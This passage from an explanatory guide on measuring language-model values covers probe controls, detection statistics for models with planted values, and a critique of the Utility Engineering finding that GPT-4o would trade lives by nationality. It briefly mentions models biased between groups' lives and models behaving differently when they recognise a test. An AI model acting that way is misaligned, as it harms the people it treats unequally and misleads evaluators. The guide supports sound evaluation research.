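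When Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description with a completed PVQ-40, so that the model had to infer the value, the average match with human patterns fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that a prompt made OLMo 2 Instruct express the intended value in 54 per cent of its replies, while training alone did so in 4 per cent. Prompted personas are an easy first check, and a probe that can't distinguish them is probably useless. But in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, personas did little to bring self-reports closer to behaviour, so they can't replace trained models.

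### Controls for activation probes

Planted models can also test an activation probe, the kind of classifier that reads a model's internal numbers. High accuracy isn't enough, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. They gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of classifier to predict it. Since the labels had no meaning, the classifier could succeed only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as:

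selectivity = accuracy on the real task – accuracy on the control task

For honesty, the evaluator could toss a coin for each manuscript and give every reply to that manuscript the same label, heads or tails. Suppose that, on new replies to the same manuscripts, the classifier identifies honest replies with 92 per cent accuracy and the coin labels with 85 per cent. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 7 points, so it may have learned to recognise the manuscripts. Testing it on manuscripts it has never seen would prevent such recognition from raising its accuracy.

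Researchers now also compare activation probes with simple baselines. Agarwal trained a probe to predict which banned ingredients his model would leave out of a recipe, and it was right 83.8 per cent of the time. Always guessing the most common outcome overall is right 65 per cent of the time. Guessing the usual outcome for each ingredient is a stronger baseline, because the model avoided heavy cream 94 per cent of the time but garlic only 19 per cent. That method is right 77.4 per cent of the time without using the activations, so the activations added only 6.4 points.

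A classifier given only the text is another baseline. Earlier studies asked models to predict labels calculated from their own activations and treated success as introspection. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input text, in numerical form, matched or outperformed the models. If a classifier given only the words of a reply identifies honesty as accurately as the activation probe, the probe may be detecting only information already in the text.

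To test whether the model uses the information the probe reads, the evaluator adds the probe's learned direction to the model's activations while the model reviews a manuscript, then subtracts it in another run. If the direction affects honesty, the model should name the main fault more often when the direction is added and less often when it is subtracted. Random directions of the same size should not have this effect, nor should a direction for another property, such as formality. The evaluator also has to check that the altered model still writes sensible feedback, because a large enough change to the activations can disrupt any behaviour.

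Atkinson and colleagues compared the internal components that mattered for a model's choices with those that mattered for its reports. The similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones. This measure could eventually help evaluators judge reports that they can't check against behaviour. But all the models with accurate reports started from the later saved version and all those with inaccurate reports from the earlier one, so the difference may partly reflect the starting version.

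Planted values can make activation probes, like self-reports, look better than they are. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the success of such methods depends strongly on how researchers trained the model. It describes earlier work in which amplifying the average difference in activations between a narrowly trained model and the original was often enough to reveal the planted behaviour. Mixing unrelated examples into the training made the behaviour harder to find. An evaluator should therefore mix unrelated examples in with the honesty examples, since a commercial model doesn't learn its values by training on book reviews alone.

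### From detection rates to a flagged model

Suppose an evaluator tests the probe on 20 models with confirmed planted honesty and 20 controls, and the probe flags every model that scores above a cut-off chosen in advance. If it flags 18 of the planted models and 6 of the controls, it detects 90 per cent of models with the value and wrongly flags 30 per cent of those without it.

The company with the manuscript service wants to know how likely a flagged model is to have the value, which also depends on how common the value is. If one model in ten has it, the expected results for 100 models are:

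| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the value | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Lacks the value | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Only 9 of the 36 flagged models, or 25 per cent, have the value. If half of all models had it, the same probe would be correct for 75 per cent of the models it flagged. A negative result is more useful in this example, because only 1 of the 64 unflagged models has the value.

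The error rates are uncertain because so few models were tested. The 95 per cent interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 15 to 52 per cent. Even if the detection rate is exactly 90 per cent, the share of flagged models that have the value could be from about 16 to 41 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater, because 20 copies of one base model give less information than 20 unrelated models.

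A stricter cut-off can raise the share of flagged models that have the value. If it flagged 14 of the planted models and only 1 of the controls, that share would be about 61 per cent, though the probe would miss 30 per cent of the models that have the value. The evaluator should choose the new cut-off on one group of models and estimate its error rates on another, or the rates will look lower than they are.

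The company could also give flagged models a second test. If that test had the original error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, half of the models that both tests flagged would have the value. A second questionnaire would probably repeat many of the first one's errors, so it would be better to examine the feedback the models give on real manuscripts.

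## Judging a published claim about a model's values

A company that reads about a model's values in a paper or news report usually hasn't tested the model itself, but it can still check whether the published evidence supports each step from the model's answers to the conclusion. For example, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Utility Engineering* that language models form coherent value systems as they become more capable, and that these systems contain disturbing priorities. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

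### Forced choices and fitted utilities

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and they presented the options in both orders. There were 124,750 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm that focused on pairs whose utilities looked close and on outcomes it had seldom compared.

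They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices. It resembles the Bradley-Terry model, but gives each outcome two numbers, an average utility (μ) and a variance (σ²). The probability that the language model prefers outcome x to outcome y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ – μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference into a probability. Suppose a cure for a disease has an average utility of 1.0 and a free car has 0.2. If each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the cure 79 per cent of the time. If each has a variance of 2, this drops to 66 per cent because the choices are more erratic.

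### What coherence means here

Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence in several ways. They looked at how decisively a model preferred the same outcome when a question was repeated with the options in both orders. They also counted how often its choices formed a cycle, such as preferring a car to a horse, a horse to a kayak, and a kayak to a car. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. Coin tosses would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles. The researchers also checked how well the fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit. All three measures improved with models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

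More capable models also treated gambles more consistently. For example, the utility of a 50 per cent chance of $100 was closer to the average of the utilities of getting $100 and getting nothing.

These results are good evidence that the larger models did not answer at random. But a program that always chose the longer description would also avoid cycles, and fitted utilities would predict its choices almost perfectly. Coherence therefore can't show that the choices come from values. Many comparisons are also easy for any model that understands them, since almost everyone would prefer a kayak to an asteroid strike. Larger models understand text better, so their choices could become more coherent simply because they have learned which events people welcome.

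### How the data produce ten lives for one

To compare lives, the researchers varied both the number of people and their country. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of lives, a is how much the utility rises as N grows, and b is the utility of one life. If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives with the same utility as one Japanese life is:

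exchange rate = e^((b for Japan – b for the United States) / a)

The next table shows how sensitive this number is, using invented values.

| Difference in b | a | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.46 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.32 | 0.2 | 5 |

The first two rows have the same difference between countries. The exchange rate is much higher in the second row only because the model's utilities depend less on the number of lives. A mild preference between countries can therefore produce an alarming rate when the response to numbers is weak. In the third row, a shift of 0.14 in utility, on a scale from about –3 to 3, halves the rate. If *a* differs between countries, the rate also depends on how many lives are at stake, so no single number describes it.

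GPT-4o's answers, analyzed by the same method, implied that it valued one atheist life as much as roughly ten Christian lives, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American.

### Scoring the choices

Kane's chain of inferences, from scoring to decision, is a convenient way to examine these claims. One strength of the scoring is that the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" whichever option came first, but it consistently preferred $10,000 to the car, and the car to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always picking "A". In support, they report that averaging the two orders made the utilities fit better across many models.

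Averaging would improve the fit just as much if the model had a bias towards "A" that overrode its weaker preferences. The scoring works under either explanation, but the better fit doesn't show that the model is signalling indifference.

Khan and colleagues, whose tests of answer formats are described earlier, also tested what GPT-4o does when it can decline to choose. They had it compare the lives of people from 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. When a five-point scale added a neutral option, it answered "no preference" for every pair.

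A possible reply, from Mazeika and colleagues' paper, is that a model may deny favouring one country when asked outright, while the pattern of its choices reveals that it does. This is plausible, because "all lives are equal" is the answer a model would learn to give. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so they did not recalculate the exchange rates. And a habit of breaking ties in Japan's favour can't by itself explain an exchange rate of ten to one, because there is no tie once one option saves more people.

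The neutral answers still limit what anyone can conclude. The forced choices show which lives GPT-4o favours when it must choose, but not that it would favour any when free to treat people equally.

The researchers removed any group of people whose utilities fitted the curve poorly, using a mean squared error of 0.05 as the cut-off. The remaining groups fitted well partly because of this rule, so their good fit is weak evidence that the curve describes GPT-4o's choices in general.

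### Generalising to other wordings and tasks

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini depended on how the questions were presented. They reworded the questions, translated them into six other languages, added typing errors and changed the labels of the options. They also placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. The utilities correlated highly across all these versions, and utilities measured at different temperature settings had correlations above 0.99.

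These checks support the broad ranking of outcomes, at least in two related models. They provide much less support for the exchange rates, because the researchers correlated utilities rather than exchange rates. The table of invented values shows that a change too small to noticeably affect such a correlation can halve an exchange rate.

The original question is also ambiguous. It describes the options as observations about the world, so a model might compare two pieces of news without assuming that saving one group means losing the other. In an informal test, a reader re-ran the released code with options that stated who would be saved and who would die. GPT-4o's exchange rates fell from about 6.2 to 1.7 American lives per Japanese life, and from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life. The order of the groups stayed the same, but most of the difference between them disappeared. This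 was one person's test of one alternative wording, so it can't establish the correct rate, if there is one.

Mazeika replied that the researchers had meant to compare the states of the world implied by each piece of news, so he would expect different utilities when the options describe different states. He agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason first brings the exchange rates much closer to one. His reply is a reasonable defence of the measurements but a poor one of the headline, because most people would take "willing to trade" to mean a choice about who lives.

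In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task surrounding the question. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 50, either while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before each choice.

The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three conditions.

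Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shifted by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. This figure should be interpreted carefully, because their exchange rate is one utility divided by another, whereas the ten-to-one rate is a number of lives. A ratio of utilities becomes unstable when the lower utility is close to zero. The factor also compares the largest of five ratios with the smallest, and these would differ somewhat by chance even if the task had no effect.

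The evidence on rankings is stronger because it includes a comparison between the effect of changing the task and the effects of other changes. In a separate experiment on opinions about countries, changing the task significantly affected 37 per cent of the comparisons for Llama 3.3 70B. Paraphrasing affected 10 per cent and changing the temperature 5 per cent, which is about what chance would produce.

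Someone who thinks models have stable values could object that a model writing a video script is guessing what its user would say. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user expects. Their study also didn't include GPT-4o, so it can't determine the size of the original exchange rates. It still gives a company good reason to test a model on the task it will perform. Of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least sensitive. If that pattern holds in more models, greater capability could make choices more coherent within one task but less stable across tasks.

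### Extrapolating to behaviour

To test whether models act on their utilities, Mazeika and colleagues asked them open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This connects the utilities to a second answer format, but the questions are still hypothetical. An answer about a painting is little help in predicting whether GPT-4o would favour Japanese patients over American ones.

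The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the utilities from the models' internal activations, and the classifiers were more accurate for larger models. But the classifiers may only be detecting whether an event is good or bad, and their accuracy doesn't show that the models use this information to choose.

Mazeika has argued that what a language model says is, in effect, what it does. That is true of text that people rely on, but not of the letter "A" in a questionnaire, which nobody relies on. Trhlik and colleagues cite later work that links fitted preferences to models' advice and refusals, so these utilities may well predict some behaviour, but whether the exchange rates between lives do so needs to be tested separately.

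An evaluator could test the published exchange rate between Japanese and American lives by asking GPT-4o to rank funding requests from clinics that differ only in country and the number of patients they expect to save, with ties allowed. If the rate applied to this task, GPT-4o would rank a clinic that expected to save one Japanese patient above one that expected to save five Americans. If GPT-4o ranked the clinics by the number of patients saved, the rate would not extend even to a simple allocation task.

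### Deciding what to do about it

Mazeika and colleagues recommend changing models' utilities directly, which they call utility control. To demonstrate it, they used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate six citizens for each question, with profiles drawn from American census data, and had the simulated citizens vote on which outcome was better. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes. Its agreement with the majority on test questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

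The training clearly changed the model's forced choices. However, the 12,746 questions covered only 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 68 questions on average. The model had therefore probably seen most of the test outcomes during training, though in different pairs. Llama 3.1 8B named its highest-utility option in only 36.6 per cent of free-text answers before the training and 30.0 per cent after. Changing this model's utilities might therefore do little to change what users see.

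A developer considering such training would need evidence that the unwanted choices lead to harm and that the training reduces it. The developer would also have to justify using simulated citizens, whose votes may reflect stereotypes.

### The strongest claim the evidence supports

When models available in early 2025 had to choose between short descriptions of outcomes, the more capable ones chose more decisively and consistently, and a single set of utilities predicted their choices better. In two versions of GPT-4o, the broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same under many changes in presentation. When forced to choose, GPT-4o favoured lives in some countries over others, but the size of this preference depended heavily on the wording, and the preference disappeared in a test that allowed neutral answers.

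The finding is still useful, because some companies may force models to make such choices, for example by having them rank applicants with no ties allowed. But it doesn't justify saying that GPT-4o is willing to sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person.

### How much evidence different uses need

The careful version would be enough for an article about how models answer questions, but not for a hospital deciding whether to use a model. The next table lists minimum checks for four uses, based on the errors described in earlier sections. Higher stakes may call for more checks.

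| Use | Minimum checks | Result that should stop the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a model's answers | Both option orders, several fair wordings, and a version with a neutral option | The preference reverses with the order or wording, or nearly all answers become neutral |
| Ranking models | The same checks for every model, plus estimates of response bias, reliability across wordings and the effect of capability | The interval for the difference between two models includes zero, or their order depends on the wording |
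| Tracking one model over versions | The same items, prompts, settings and judge for each version, with repeated tests of both | The change is no larger than the variation between runs and wordings of the old version |
| Deciding on a release | Realistic tasks under the intended system prompt, a check for test awareness, and known error rates at the cut-off | Behaviour in the tasks contradicts the score, or changes when the model recognises a test |

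If nearly all answers become neutral once a neutral option is offered, the evaluator can still describe what the model chooses when forced to pick a side, as long as the description says the choice was forced.

Many reports lack the precision needed to rank models. Suppose a second model scores 4.5 on the honesty probe, compared with 4.8 for the first. In the earlier illustration, twelve items in five wordings gave an error variance of 0.073 for comparisons between models. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.073), or 0.38, so the 95 per cent interval for the difference of 0.3 runs from about –0.45 to 1.05. The evaluator can't tell from these scores which model prioritises honesty more strongly.

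If the two scores came from an old and a new version of one model, each wording might shift both scores in similar ways, and part of the error would cancel in the difference between them. The evaluator can check this by calculating the change for each wording separately. A fall of between 0.2 and 0.4 under all five wordings would be much more convincing than the same average fall from a mix of large rises and falls. Even a consistent fall would apply only to these twelve items, because the same items could produce the same misleading change every time.

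When deciding whether to release a model, the company with the manuscript service could rely mainly on the model's feedback on weak manuscripts, and use value scores only for behaviour too rare to observe.

### What a report has to disclose

Other people can judge a claim only if the report gives them the following information:

- The exact version of each model and the dates of testing. Mazeika and colleagues' list gives a dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but names the model behind the headline only as "gpt-4o", which covers several versions. Their main text also counts 18 open models, while the list of models for most experiments has 28.
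- Every prompt in full, including the system prompt and the items. A phrase such as "who would otherwise die" can change what the model is choosing between.
- The sampling settings, which include the temperature, the number of runs, the order of the options and whether the model reasoned before answering.
- The rule for excluding answers, items or models, how many it removed, and the results with them included.
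- The raw answers, so that others can try a different scoring rule. Trhlik and colleagues released more than 1.2 million choices along with the models' reasoning.
- The result under each wording, as well as the average, with an interval that includes the variation between wordings.

Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their plans before an experiment, which makes it harder to report only the format that gives a striking result. They suggest that evaluators invite others to try to overturn the result by making reasonable changes to the method. For the exchange rates, adding a neutral option would have been an obvious change.

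### What the EU and NIST texts ask

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, the methods evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the appendix requires signatories to minimise deception by the model during evaluation and to match the context in which people are expected to use the model. By that standard, a questionnaire in an empty chat would be weak evidence of a model's values.

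The Code is voluntary, but it helps providers comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways, and the Commission will begin enforcement on 2 August 2026. The safety chapter doesn't apply to a company that only builds a manuscript service on someone else's model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models (AI 800-2). The draft sets out voluntary practices meant to support the validity, transparency and reproducibility of evaluations. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the initial public draft until 31 March 2026.

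A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, deals with uncertainty in benchmark results. NIST used statistical models to estimate each question's difficulty and to divide the variance in scores by source, much as a generalizability study does. It demonstrated the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. An evaluator could adapt the approach to values, but would have to include different wordings of the questions in the data to measure the effect of wording.

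Official guidance can also leave out interpretation, the step where the ten-for-one claim is weakest. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, excludes both how to build an evaluation and how to interpret its results. It therefore gives evaluators no guidance on whether a set of forced choices justifies a headline about the value of human lives.
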